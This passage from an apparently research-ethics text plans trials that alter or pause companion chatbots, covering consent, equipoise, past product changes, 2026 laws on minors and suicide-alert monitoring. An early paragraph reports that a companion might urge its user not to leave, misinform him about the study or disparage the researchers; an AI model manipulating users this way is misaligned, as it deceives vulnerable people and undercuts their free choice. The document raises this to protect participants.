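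Refusing to join a companion chatbot trial is also easier than refusing to join a heroin trial. The chatbot is legal and often free, so someone who declines can keep talking to it as usual, whereas a person who declined a heroin trial might have had to go back to street heroin, with its risk of overdose.

Unlike heroin, however, a companion can ask its user not to go, give him false information about the study, or tell him that the researchers don't understand their relationship. In this respect, researchers have more reason to worry about voluntariness with companions than with drugs.

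The case for accepting some doubt about consent is also weaker in the example trial. Participants in the Canadian heroin trial, published in 2009, had a good chance of benefiting: 88% of those prescribed heroin stayed in treatment for a year, compared with 54% of those on methadone. No arm of the example trial offers a comparable benefit, so the board should be stricter about the quality of consent.

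Carter and Hall's advice on when to seek consent applies well to studies of companion chatbots. The equivalent of acute withdrawal might be the day after an outage or an update that changed the companion's personality. The equivalent of intoxication might be an intimate late-night chat, which is an equally bad time to ask adults and teenagers for consent.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Capacity interviews.** A full MacCAT-CR interview takes about 15 to 20 minutes. Interviewing all 210 adults would take up to 70 hours, and most of them would feel that the researchers doubted their mental capacity. It makes more sense to ask everyone a few teach-back questions and save the full interview for people whose capacity is in doubt for a specific reason, such as being unable to describe the pause after two explanations, or appearing drunk or severely depressed.

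A user can hold unusual beliefs about a companion and still understand a consent form. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants suggested that their companion might someday transcend the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Such a belief becomes relevant if it stops the user from applying the information in the form to himself, for example if he is certain that his companion will reach him during the pause whatever the company does.

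**An independent person could take consent.** This person should not work for the company or gain from high recruitment. They would speak to each volunteer outside the app and ask what the companion had said about the study. At half an hour each, 210 conversations would take 105 hours, and each volunteer would have one more stranger learn about the relationship. Volunteers will give guarded answers to an interviewer who finds the relationship ridiculous. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, found that members of companion communities disliked even the word "user", which they felt diminished their experience.

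In the two-week study of role-play companions described in *Beyond Her*, the researchers emailed the information and consent form at least a day in advance. The decision is harder in the example trial, so a three-day waiting period seems reasonable. Some volunteers will lose interest, perhaps including those with the most chaotic lives, whom the trial most needs. Volunteers will also have three more days in which the companion could comment on the study, so the independent person should speak to them at both the start and the end of the period.

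**Renewed consent after a change.** Participants agree to a study of a particular companion, which the company can alter at any time. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study found platform changes, such as new safety limits or the retirement of a model, more disruptive than the views of friends or the public. If an update noticeably alters the companion's memory, personality or availability, the researchers should explain the change and ask participants whether they want to continue.

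Asking participants to renew their consent can distort the experiment's results. If staff ask only participants in arm B whether they still accept a less affectionate companion, the question draws attention to what the experiment is studying. Asking all three arms the same question on the same day reduces this problem, though more people may still leave arm B than arm A.

Researchers should pay participants in money or ordinary gift cards, not in extra messages, premium features or a longer subscription to the companion chatbot. *Beyond Her* paid participants A$40 by gift card, or A$30 if they completed at least six days. Money can also pressure participants to continue when they want to stop, and smaller payments for each completed questionnaire would reduce that pressure.

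Recruitment will be slower without free access, which would attract the people the researchers want. If the trial needs features that only subscribers have, the team should recruit existing subscribers. The same principle applies to withdrawal. Someone who leaves arm C gets the companion back and must never have to finish a questionnaire first.

### The charge of paternalism

Many companion users would find these safeguards insulting. Researchers don't send an independent adviser to question a man who joins a study because his girlfriend suggested it, even though people in love with other people make worse decisions than joining a questionnaire study. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the participants who compared the relationship to a drug also reported, as a group, feeling better, learning social skills and gaining the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Vasiliu, a psychiatrist,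 warns against treating adaptive behaviour as a disorder.

The objection would be decisive if researchers used the safeguards to overrule people, but the three-day wait and the conversation are there to check that the choice is really the person's own. Philosophers distinguish this from overriding a choice for someone's own good. Once a capable adult has confirmed his decision, researchers accept it, even if the interviewer thinks his love for a chatbot is foolish.

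Excluding every dependent adult would be more paternalistic than any of these checks. Requiring a relative's approval would be even worse, because it would give the family a power over an adult that the law does not give them, and would reveal the participant's relationship with the chatbot to them.

Safeguards are harder to defend when they single people out because of a questionnaire score that nobody has properly validated. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving every adult in the trial the same waiting period and independent conversation, and adding a capacity interview only when a participant's answers give reason for one. They should also tell participants that a high score is not a diagnosis.

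### Selecting and enrolling the 210 adults

The researchers should begin with the PUCAI-6 but not rely on its total score. A volunteer would qualify only if she finds her use hard to reduce and reports either distress from it or serious disruption to work, sleep or relationships. An interviewer can check this briefly by asking about the last time she tried to cut down. The team should set these rules before recruitment. It should also record hours of use and attachment separately, so that it can later tell which predicts a bad reaction to arm B or C.

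Online recruitment will attract impostors. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to a survey that offered a $4 gift certificate, and kept 43 after removing spam and answers of doubtful quality. A trial that pays more will probably attract more false applications, and applicants can easily fake a high dependence score. The enrolment video call therefore helps protect the data as well as the participants.

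*Beyond Her* excluded people who had serious mental-health conditions or were receiving psychiatric treatment. Copying that rule would make the example trial safer, but it could exclude many of the dependent adults whose reactions matter most. A better rule would exclude people currently in crisis and admit others if a clinician on the team thinks the risk is acceptable.

The order of events could be as follows:

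1. The university sends the study information outside the app.
2. The independent person talks to the volunteer, explains all three arms and asks the teach-back questions.
3. After three days, they speak again. If the volunteer still wants to join, he consents, and only then do the researchers assign him to an arm.
4. At the end of week three, participants in arm C confirm that they accept the pause, as the teenagers do.

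Suppose a 45-year-old man says at step 2 that he is joining because his companion told him the study would make her stronger. He understands the three arms, so he does not seem to lack capacity. The independent person should explain that the study won't improve the companion and may make it less affectionate for eight weeks, then ask him to reconsider. If he returns after three days and says he wants to know how he would cope without her, he has given a reason of his own and can join. If his only reason is still that she wants him to join, the researchers should not enrol him.

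During the pause, some participants in arm C may become too upset to make a careful decision. Staff shouldn't ask someone in that state to accept anything new, such as a longer pause for more money. They should honour any request to leave, however upset the person is.

### A dependent 15-year-old

A parent's signature does not make an emotionally dependent 15-year-old's own agreement voluntary. Someone independent of the study should therefore speak to her alone and ask what her parent and her companion chatbot have said about the study.

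Measuring a teenager's dependence is at least as difficult as measuring an adult's. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,589 Chinese students, whose average age was 14.6, using a five-item scale adapted from questions about craving in close human relationships. Scores correlated only weakly with addiction to short videos (0.22), which suggests that the scale measures something different. But the researchers designed it to measure emotional reliance, so a high score does not show that a teenager has lost control or that her schoolwork has suffered.

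Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.21 between dependence and emotional abuse or neglect by caregivers. A correlation this small makes dependence poor evidence that any particular child is being mistreated, but the parent who signs a dependent teenager's consent form is somewhat more likely than other parents to be abusive or neglectful. The study required a guardian's written consent, which may also have kept out some of the worst cases.

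A highly dependent 15-year-old should not enter the randomised trial, because arms B and C could both be too hard on her. With one parent's permission, she could complete the same questionnaires for eight weeks while her companion chatbot stays unchanged. If she tells the independent person that asking a parent would put her in danger, staff should not contact the parent for permission and should follow the study's plan for protecting a child at risk.

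## Assigning, changing and ending companion use in a study

Researchers who only observe a teenager's use of a companion chatbot are unlikely to harm her, but they will learn little about how it affects her. To learn more, they have to assign people a companion, change the one they have, or end their access to it. Each of these interventions can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, and the harm may continue after the study ends.

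### Equipoise

Equipoise is genuine uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for the people in it. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987 that the relevant uncertainty is among experts as a group. A doctor with a hunch that the new drug works can still enrol patients if informed colleagues honestly disagree and the trial could settle the matter.

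Freedman was writing about doctors, who owe their patients the best available treatment. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that researchers have a different duty, to avoid exploiting participants, and that a trial can be ethical without equipoise if its risks are reasonable and its findings valuable. The objection has some force here, since nobody in the example trial is being treated. But equipoise is still a useful check, because if most experts expect one arm to do worse, the researchers should have to explain why any child should be assigned to it. Equipoise doesn't show that a trial is safe, since experts can be unsure which of two dangerous arms is better.

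Experts' disagreement about giving a companion to a minor who has none is partly about policy. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited but recommends legislation anyway because some users have suffered extreme harm. Someone can support a ban without knowing whether eight weeks with a companion would make an average 14-year-old more or less lonely. But uncertainty about whether a companion is better than nothing is not enough for equipoise if something better is available, so equipoise probably fails for a lonely teenager who could text another student instead.

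The case for equipoise, meaning that informed people disagree about which condition is better, is strongest when a study alters a companion, as in Arm B. Affectionate language might keep teenagers attached to a product that does them no good, but suddenly removing that language might feel like rejection. JCOTS lists flattery, human-like design and prolonged conversations among the features associated with emotional harm, but found little evidence that they cause it.

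Whether equipoise holds for taking a companion away depends on who loses it and how. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2020 that people they paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A pause from a companion might similarly benefit a lightly attached adult. Few clinicians would expect a sudden two-week loss to go well for a dependent 16-year-old, though many would probably want her to use the companion less. In her case, equipoise may hold for a gradual reduction but not for arm C.

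### What each design can prove

| Design | What participants are exposed to | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe existing use | Questionnaires | Which users do badly, and whether heavy use or distress comes first | Other events may explain both |
| Encourage some users to cut down | Advice they can ignore | The effect of using it less, among people who take the advice | Few may take it |
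| Randomise a feature (arm B) | A companion that behaves differently | The effect of changing that feature | The change may upset people more than the feature matters |
| Pause use for a time (arm C) | Loss of the companion | The effect of an interruption | The most attached people leave or find a substitute |
| Assign a companion to non-users | A new product and perhaps a new attachment | The effect of starting | Paid users may differ from people who seek a companion out |
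| Show transcripts | Someone else's conversation | Preferences and first impressions | Reading one chat differs from having a relationship |
| Use simulated users | Nothing, since no person takes part | How the product responds | No information about how people react |

Encouraging participants to cut down is attractive for studies of minors because nobody loses access to their companion against their will. Researchers offer help with cutting down to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then compare the two halves, including those who ignored the help. To estimate the effect of cutting down, they divide the difference in outcome by the difference in the share of people who cut down. This estimate is valid only if the encouragement affects the outcome solely by reducing use, which is doubtful if it includes a friendly weekly conversation.

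A trial that offers minors help to cut down on companion use loses statistical power if only some of them cut down. With 100 minors per group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect on those who cut down rises from about 0.4 standard deviations if everyone does to 1.0 if only 40% do. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would then require about six times as many participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share who cut down.

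If participants in Arm B get worse when their companion stops showing affection, the cause may be that the affection was good for them or that they noticed it disappear. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning new users either a warm or a reserved companion, but that would give companions to people who had none. For minors, it is probably better to accept the ambiguity than to do this.

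The result of a pause is even easier to misread. People who stop smoking often feel worse for the first few weeks, even though smoking was bad for them. Similarly, if participants in arm C are miserable in week four, that shows that losing a companion hurts, but not whether having one helps. Participants who end the pause early also make its effect harder to detect. If 30 of 100 minors end the pause almost at once and it has no effect on them, the effect on the other 70 would have to be about 0.57 standard deviations for the trial to detect it.

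### Adults first

Drug developers usually test on adults before children, and often on adolescents before younger children. The same order makes sense here. The researchers could run arm C with the 210 adults, look at the results for those aged 18 to 25, and only then decide whether to offer any version of it to 16- and 17-year-olds.

A bad result in adults is a good reason not to run the study with teenagers, since there is little reason to think they would cope better. A good result is a weaker reason to proceed, because adults often have jobs, partners and older friendships to fall back on, while a 15-year-old may be using the companion to rehearse her first serious conversations.

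Testing in adults first also takes time, while teenagers keep using companions that nobody has tested on them. Researchers can observe minors' existing use without waiting for the adult results.

### What happened when companies changed companions

The best-documented case of a change to a companion is Replika's. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had previously reciprocated sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users, including some who had never paid for the feature, reported that their companion's personality had also changed. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

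*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to classify the emotion in 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people were posting far more overall, the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. That share rose by 11 percentage points, or by 12 after comparison with the same weeks of 2022. It stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, which is almost as long as the data run. A later Replika update produced no such rise.

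The posts are good evidence that the update upset people on the forums. De Freitas and colleagues also describe them as evidence of worse mental health, which goes too far for this part of the work. Software that labels a post "sad" doesn't diagnose the person who wrote it, and people who were indifferent to the change had little reason to post. Moderators were worried enough to put up links to suicide prevention hotlines, but nobody counted how many users were at risk.

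De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if they permanently lost various things. On a 100-point scale, the users rated their expected mourning at 64 for the companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Yet they expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app. In a separate survey, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than one with a close friend, but not as close as one with a close relative. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika communities, so the results describe enthusiasts. People also often predict their own feelings badly.

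The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some grieved as if a person had died, others were barely affected, and some tried to recreate their companions on another service.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people valued for its warmth, with GPT-5. It restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o within days, then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Lee and colleagues studied the August change through 41,867 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners. They also interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women and most aged 35 to 44. Interviewees tried to recover their companions by rewriting the chatbot's instructions or moving to another company's product. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign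 to keep GPT-4o and found that people were angriest about having no choice. No study appears to have measured users' mental health before and after the final retirement.

The case closest to arm C involved minors. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. News reports described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters. These accounts are believable and a board should take them seriously, but they don't show how many teenagers were distressed. Researchers had almost four weeks to measure mood and sleep before the cutoff, but no one seems to have published a before-and-after study.

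### What this means for arms B and C

None of these events was much like a planned pause. Replika's users didn't know why the change had happened or whether it would end. Participants in arm C would know both and could stop the pause themselves, which should make it easier to bear. But the 210 adults are in the trial because they are dependent, so they may react worse than the average forum member.

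The Replika case is in some ways a closer match for arm B. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people mourn because they feel the original companion has gone, and expected a companion that turned colder to have the same effect. The researchers should therefore write and test the companion's reply to a participant who says "I love you". A blunt change of subject would repeat what hurt Replika's users. A reply such as "I'm glad our talks matter to you" neither declares love nor rebuffs the participant.

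In arm C, the university should announce the start of the pause on a plain screen that gives the companion's return date. The companion shouldn't say goodbye. Participants may rebuild it elsewhere, as some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees did, so the weekly questionnaire should ask about other chatbots. Otherwise the researchers could conclude that the pause was harmless even if half the arm had spent it talking to a copy of the companion.

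The comparison group needs the same weekly call and questionnaires as the paused group, since lonely people may value the contact. Pausing each participant's companion use at a randomly chosen time would provide a larger sample, but would expose three times as many people to the most doubtful part of the study.

### The law in December 2026

Early state laws mostly regulated what a companion does rather than minors' access to it. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI, respond to signs of suicidal thinking and filter sexually explicit content for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). For users the provider knows to be minors, the law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Researchers can't remove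 that reminder from one arm of a study to get a cleaner comparison.

Other states followed. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and 10 of the new laws had provisions for minors. Washington's HB 2225 bars sexually explicit and otherwise harmful content for minors. In September, California added a requirement that developers assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

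New York's law goes much further and will affect research most. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars operators from providing 12 kinds of feature to users they know are under 18. With these users, a chatbot may not flatter them, offer personal opinions, or suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them. It also may not use personal information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. The law covers general chatbots as well as dedicated companions.

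Arm A will therefore be unlawful for a minor in New York, because a companion that behaves "as usual" does most of these prohibited things. Even arm B would break the law if its companion remembered the minor's argument with a friend last week. The law's boundaries are also unclear. A policy analyst quoted by ABC News asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins, and a review board could ask the same about a reply such as "I'm glad our talks matter to you".

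Congress has not settled on a national rule. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban companions for minors. Senator Hawley's office announced that a committee approved it unanimously on 30 April (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its own online safety package in June by 267 to 117. The package left out a duty of care that senators consider essential. A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, which Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes. Congress still had no consensus in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), and the GUARD Act does not appear to have become law by early December.

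Researchers planning a long trial should still read the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025). As introduced, the bill would have made companies freeze every existing chatbot account on the day the law took effect, until the user proved their age. All 510 participants would then have lost access, as if they had been assigned to arm C. The committee replaced the whole text in May, so the details may have changed.

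Companies also set their own age limits. Replika is for adults, Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat, and ChatGPT accepts users from age 13. These are contract terms, which a company can change or waive, unlike statutes.

### May a study give minors a product they are barred from using?

If a statute bars giving minors a companion chatbot, researchers can't assign one to them in a study. An ethics board's approval and a parent's permission don't override state law, and New York's law has no exception for studies of minors. One of its exemptions mentions "research", but it covers only chatbots that help users with research or technical tasks and cannot talk about anything else. Under drug law, the FDA can authorise researchers to give participants an unapproved drug, but New York has no equivalent for companion chatbots.

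A university could be the operator, which the New York State Senate defines as any person or association that provides a covered companion to a user. Researchers who give a 15-year-old a chatbot they built meet that definition, and they know her age because they checked it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data, which could include the study's results. A consent form clause waiving this liability would be void.

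The law excludes an operator's "agents" from its protection, but a teenager who joins a study is not acting on the university's behalf in any ordinary sense. A board shouldn't let children's safety depend on an argument that participants are agents.

Whether the law applies depends on where the user physically is. A trial based in New York could enrol teenagers in another state that allows the companion, and a trial based elsewhere could exclude New Yorkers. Under either plan, the law would still apply to a participant from New Jersey who spends a weekend in Manhattan. The law also affects studies of adults, because an operator must check a New York user's age by an accepted method before it provides any of the 12 features. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous.

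If only a company's rule bars a 16-year-old from using its product, the researchers could ask the company for written permission. A board should then ask why the company considers the product suitable for a 16-year-old in the study but not outside it. Closer supervision might be a good reason for a 20-minute laboratory session, but hardly for eight weeks of use at home.

Observing minors who already use an adult product is different, because the researchers don't supply it. They shouldn't help anyone get past an age check or give the company participants' names, since the company would probably close the accounts. This rules out arm B on such products, because the company can't alter a minor's companion without learning that the user is a minor. The 300 minors in the example trial would have to be users of products that admit minors, and the results might not apply to teenagers who lied about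 their age to use a more intimate product.

New York's law also creates an opportunity for research, because companion features will change for many teenagers on 1 January whether or not anyone studies them. Researchers could question teenagers in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after that date, and compare how their answers change. Participants would face little more risk than that of answering a questionnaire. The comparison would fail if companies changed their products nationwide, and it would weaken if teenagers moved to services that don't check ages. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers have little time to comply, and researchers have no longer than that to collect their first round of answers.

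### The exit plan

A board should see the plan for the end of the study before anyone enrols. The most common promise will be that participants get their companion back, but researchers may not be able to keep it. Suppose the example trial starts on 7 December 2026 and includes New York. A 16-year-old there in arm C would lose her companion on 28 December. When the pause ended on 11 January, the company could no longer lawfully give her the affectionate version. Researchers need to check what the law will allow on the last day of the study as well as on the first.

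Restored access has to include the companion's memory and settings, since a companion with no memory of its user may feel like another loss. Before the trial, the company should agree in writing to keep both, along with the same version of the model if it can. Participants should also be able to download their conversations before a pause begins. At the end, the researchers could ask each adult in arm B whether to bring the affectionate language back, since some may have come to prefer the companion without it.

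People whom a study introduced to a companion need a different plan. If the study gave them a free subscription, they lose that access when it ends. The Replika trial suggests that many will stop without difficulty. For the others, researchers could reduce access gradually over two or three weeks. No trial seems to have shown that tapering is easier than stopping at once, and a limit set too high has no effect. Character.AI's initial two-hour cap, for example, would not have affected a teenager who chatted for 40 minutes a day. A cap based on each person's average, such as three-quarters of it in the first week and half in the second, would at least reduce everyone's use.

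Researchers need to explain any deception soon after the participant's last session. In the example trial, they tell everyone about all three arms but might not tell people in arms A and B which one they are in. Afterwards, they should tell those in arm B that the researchers made the companion less affectionate and that nothing the participants said caused it. A person should tell them this, because some may have spent eight weeks wondering what they had done wrong. During the trial, the companion shouldn't deny the change if a participant asks about it. A fixed reply that the study may affect how it talks would avoid a lie without revealing the arm.

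Researchers could follow up with a call after one week and short questionnaires after one and three months, covering mood, sleep, companion use and contact with other people. The Replika forums stayed unusually negative for nearly a month, so a single questionnaire on the last day would be too early. Participants who leave the study partway should be offered the same follow-up.

Companies may also change or close a product during the eight weeks. The researchers should decide in advance what they will do.

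| Event | Response for participants | Response for the data |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes how the companion talks | Explain it and ask everyone whether they want to continue | Record the date and compare the arms before and after it |
| The company announces that it will retire the model | End all pauses at once, so that people can use the companion while it lasts | Stop the comparison of arm C with arm A on that date |
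| The product closes without notice | Call dependent participants first, then everyone else, and help them to save any conversations they can | Continue the questionnaires, if participants agree, as a study of the loss |
| A new law removes features for minors | Tell teenagers and parents before it takes effect | Analyse affected participants separately |

An update reaches arms A and B at the same time, so the comparison between them may still be valid. Arm C is more likely to be affected, because a participant could return from the pause to an updated companion that everyone else has had two weeks to get used to. Starting participants in several groups, a few weeks apart, would prevent one update from disrupting every pause.

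### Arm C for a dependent 16-year-old

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to her companion until two in the morning, has twice failed to cut down and wants to try again. Like any highly dependent minor, she should not enter arm C. But researchers who only observe her will not learn what helps. A small separate study could offer her a much milder interruption, once adults, including some aged 18 to 25, have tried it without serious trouble.

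For the first three weeks, the participant uses the companion as usual and answers a few questions each morning about mood, sleep and loneliness. In weeks four and five, software on her phone blocks the companion after 10 p.m. on five of the 14 evenings, chosen at random but never two in a row. She can lift the block with one tap and no explanation. In the last three weeks, she decides whether to keep any limit. The company that runs the companion has no part in this, so the companion keeps its memory and manner, and she can go back to it the next morning.

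One parent's permission would probably be enough, because an evening without an app is like an ordinary household rule and an ethics board could reasonably call it minimal risk. The independent person who speaks to the girl before she agrees should check that cutting down is her own idea. If the idea is mainly her mother's, she can answer the questionnaires without having the app blocked.

The researchers compare each teenager's mornings after blocked evenings with her own mornings after ordinary ones, so differences between teenagers matter much less. If σ is the standard deviation of one person's daily mood scores, the standard error of the average difference for 40 teenagers is σ × √(1/5 + 1/9) ÷ √40, or about 0.09σ. The study could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.25σ. This assumes that days are independent and that the block affects everyone equally, so the smallest detectable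 difference will be somewhat larger in practice. If participants lift the block on 40% of the evenings, it rises to about 0.41σ. These figures aren't comparable with the original trial's 0.4 standard deviations, which is based on differences between people.

The main drawback of this design is reduced realism. One evening without a companion can't show whether distress during a two-week absence would peak on the fourth day and then fade, or keep growing. A teenager may also talk to the companion more before 10 p.m. to make up for the block, so the researchers need to record her total use. Everyone in the study wants to cut down, which makes them unlike dependent teenagers who don't. Forty participants are also far too few to detect a rare but serious harm.

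Service outages could supply a little of the missing realism, since they happen anyway and nobody chooses who experiences them. The teenagers are already answering questions every morning, so if the companion goes down for two days in week seven, the researchers can compare those mornings with the rest without having taken the companion away from anyone.

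## Monitoring for harm and protecting private conversations

Researchers who ask teenagers every week how they feel will sometimes learn that one of them is in danger. Someone has to be assigned to read the answers and act on them before the first questionnaire goes out. Participants' conversations with the chatbot may contain earlier and clearer warnings, but they are also among the most private records a study can hold, and the researchers will rarely have the only copy.

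### What to watch for and how fast to respond

The table proposes time limits for the example trial. State law may set the deadline for reporting abuse, and the other limits are matters of judgement.

| Sign | Where staff may see it | First response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide attempt, a plan the person means to carry out, or immediate danger from someone else | Weekly call, message to staff, chats | Call emergency services and stay in contact | At once |
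| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm without immediate danger | Questionnaire, weekly call, chats | A clinician phones the participant | The same day if possible, and always within 24 hours |
| Abuse or neglect | Weekly call, chats | A named member of staff reports it to the authorities | As soon as staff suspect it |
| Sexual content from the companion to a minor | Chats, a parent's complaint | A clinician speaks to the teenager, and staff alert the company without naming the teenager | The next working day |
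| Worsening isolation | Questions about friends, school and sleep | Staff raise it on the weekly call | Within a week |

A teenager may fill in a questionnaire late on a Saturday night, when no clinician is on duty. The team can pay for weekend cover or open the questionnaire only when a clinician is available. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts should see a crisis line's number on the next screen, whatever the hour. Staff should also start every call by asking where the participant is, because a teenager who needs an ambulance may be staying with another parent rather than at the home address.

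Monitoring should continue after companion use stops. In a study in *Beyond Her*, 102 adults used role-play companions for a week and then went without them for a week. Participants who began with problems such as depression or loneliness felt some relief while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depression worsened after they stopped. No comparison group kept using the companions, so stopping may not have been the cause. The timing of risky content in these users' chats also varied more, so checks at fixed intervals could easily miss it.

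*Beyond Her* measured depression with the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 questionnaire that omits the question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers sometimes choose it because they have nobody to respond when a participant reports such thoughts. That reason would be hard to defend in a trial that takes companion chatbots away from dependent users.

### A trial in which most teenagers triggered an alert

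Few published studies describe a safety plan. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* (Park, Singh and Wisniewski, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of mental health chatbots for young people. Only four described support for participants' safety, eight discussed data confidentiality, and none mentioned mandatory reporting. The review reports that in one of the four, a 12-week trial, 10 of 18 participants (56%) triggered at least one alert for suicidal thoughts.

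The original paper, *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (Nicol, Wang and colleagues, 2022), gives a slightly different figure, 10 of 17 (59%). The researchers randomised 18 teenagers but left one out of the analysis after medical records showed that the teenager was ineligible.

The participants were 13 to 17 years old and had recently been diagnosed with depression or anxiety. Ten used Woebot, a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, and the others waited for it while receiving their usual care. All were due to complete the PHQ-9 online six times.

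The alerts about suicidal thoughts came from the questionnaire, though someone who read only the review might suppose that the chatbot had detected the thoughts or caused them. Teenagers in both groups triggered alerts: four of the ten with the chatbot and six of the seven without it. The waiting group had been more depressed at the start (14.9 points out of 27, compared with 10.1), so the difference is weak evidence of any effect the chatbot had on suicidal thoughts.

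Four teenagers triggered one alert each, four triggered three each and two triggered six each, for a total of 28. Even if everyone completed every questionnaire, more than a quarter of the questionnaires triggered an alert.

Each alert went by email to the study team. The lead researcher then contacted the teenager's doctor and a child psychiatrist. The doctor could assess the teenager or ask the psychiatrist to do it by phone, and the team aimed for a psychiatric consultation within 24 hours. The psychiatrist interviewed four participants, spoke to their mothers and helped refer two of them for continuing psychiatric care. One parent reported a visit to an emergency department.

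Nicol and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was safe, but a trial with 17 people is too small to establish that. The trial is more useful as evidence about monitoring workload. The 300 minors in the example trial are ordinary companion users, so alerts should be less frequent among them than among patients with a recent diagnosis. But Nicol and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of severe depression or a psychiatric hospital stay in the previous month, and researchers who recruit online may enrol such people without knowing it.

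Their system also relied on doctors who already knew the teenagers. Many participants recruited online will have no such doctor, or one the team has never met. The researchers should record a doctor's name and an emergency contact at enrolment, but they also need their own clinicians to act when neither can be reached. Those clinicians may need a licence in the state where the participant is.

### How many alerts to expect

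Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the 300 minors would disclose suicidal thoughts to someone who asked them carefully, and that the screening questionnaire catches 80% of these 30 teenagers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 270. It would then produce 24 true alerts and 27 false ones, and miss 6 teenagers. Slightly more than half of the alerts would be false, even though the screen is right about most people, because there are nine times as many teenagers without suicidal thoughts as with them.

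The team can change the threshold, for example by flagging anyone who reports such thoughts on "several days" instead of only those who report them "nearly every day". The strict and sensitive settings below are also assumptions.

| Threshold | Caught | Wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 4% | 18 | 11 | 12 | 62% |
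| Middle | 80% | 10% | 24 | 27 | 6 | 47% |
| Sensitive | 90% | 20% | 27 | 54 | 3 | 33% |

The middle threshold catches six more teenagers than the strict one but adds 16 false alerts. The sensitive threshold catches only three more than the middle one and adds another 27 false alerts. If each alert takes a clinician 45 minutes, catching those last three teenagers takes about 22 extra hours, which seems well worth the time.

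The sensitive threshold would no longer be the better choice if every alert went straight to a parent. Then 54 families would hear that their child might be suicidal when the child was not, and some of those teenagers would answer less honestly the following week. The example trial should therefore use the sensitive threshold but have a clinician talk to each flagged teenager before anyone considers telling the parents.

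Even at the middle threshold, 51 calls would take about 38 hours. The team would need five clinicians to finish within a day if all 300 minors answered on the same Monday, but one clinician could just manage if 60 answered each weekday. Alerts also recur. In the trial by Nicol and colleagues, six of the ten teenagers who triggered an alert did so at least three times. Eight weekly rounds with 51 alerts each would take about 306 hours, not including calls to the 210 dependent adults.

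If only 2% of the minors disclosed suicidal thoughts, the middle threshold would produce about five true alerts and 29 false ones. The team should budget for the false alerts, even if it is tempted to raise the threshold or stop calling promptly.

### Independent monitoring and a stopping rule

The Common Rule requires ethics boards to check, where appropriate, that researchers will monitor the data to keep participants safe. For riskier trials, researchers usually appoint a data and safety monitoring board, a small group that can see each arm's results while the trial is running. It should be independent of the research team and any company involved, since both may want the trial to finish. The example trial's board needs at least an adolescent psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who knows how companion chatbots work.

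A stopping rule is of little use if everyone reaches the risky part at once. If all 170 people in arm C lost access to their companions on the same day, most of the harm could happen before the monitors met. The researchers should divide them into five equal groups and start the groups three weeks apart. Each group's pause would then end a week before the next group's began, which would give the monitors time to look at the results.

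The rule below could go into the protocol, assuming that the ethics board allows minors into arm C at all.

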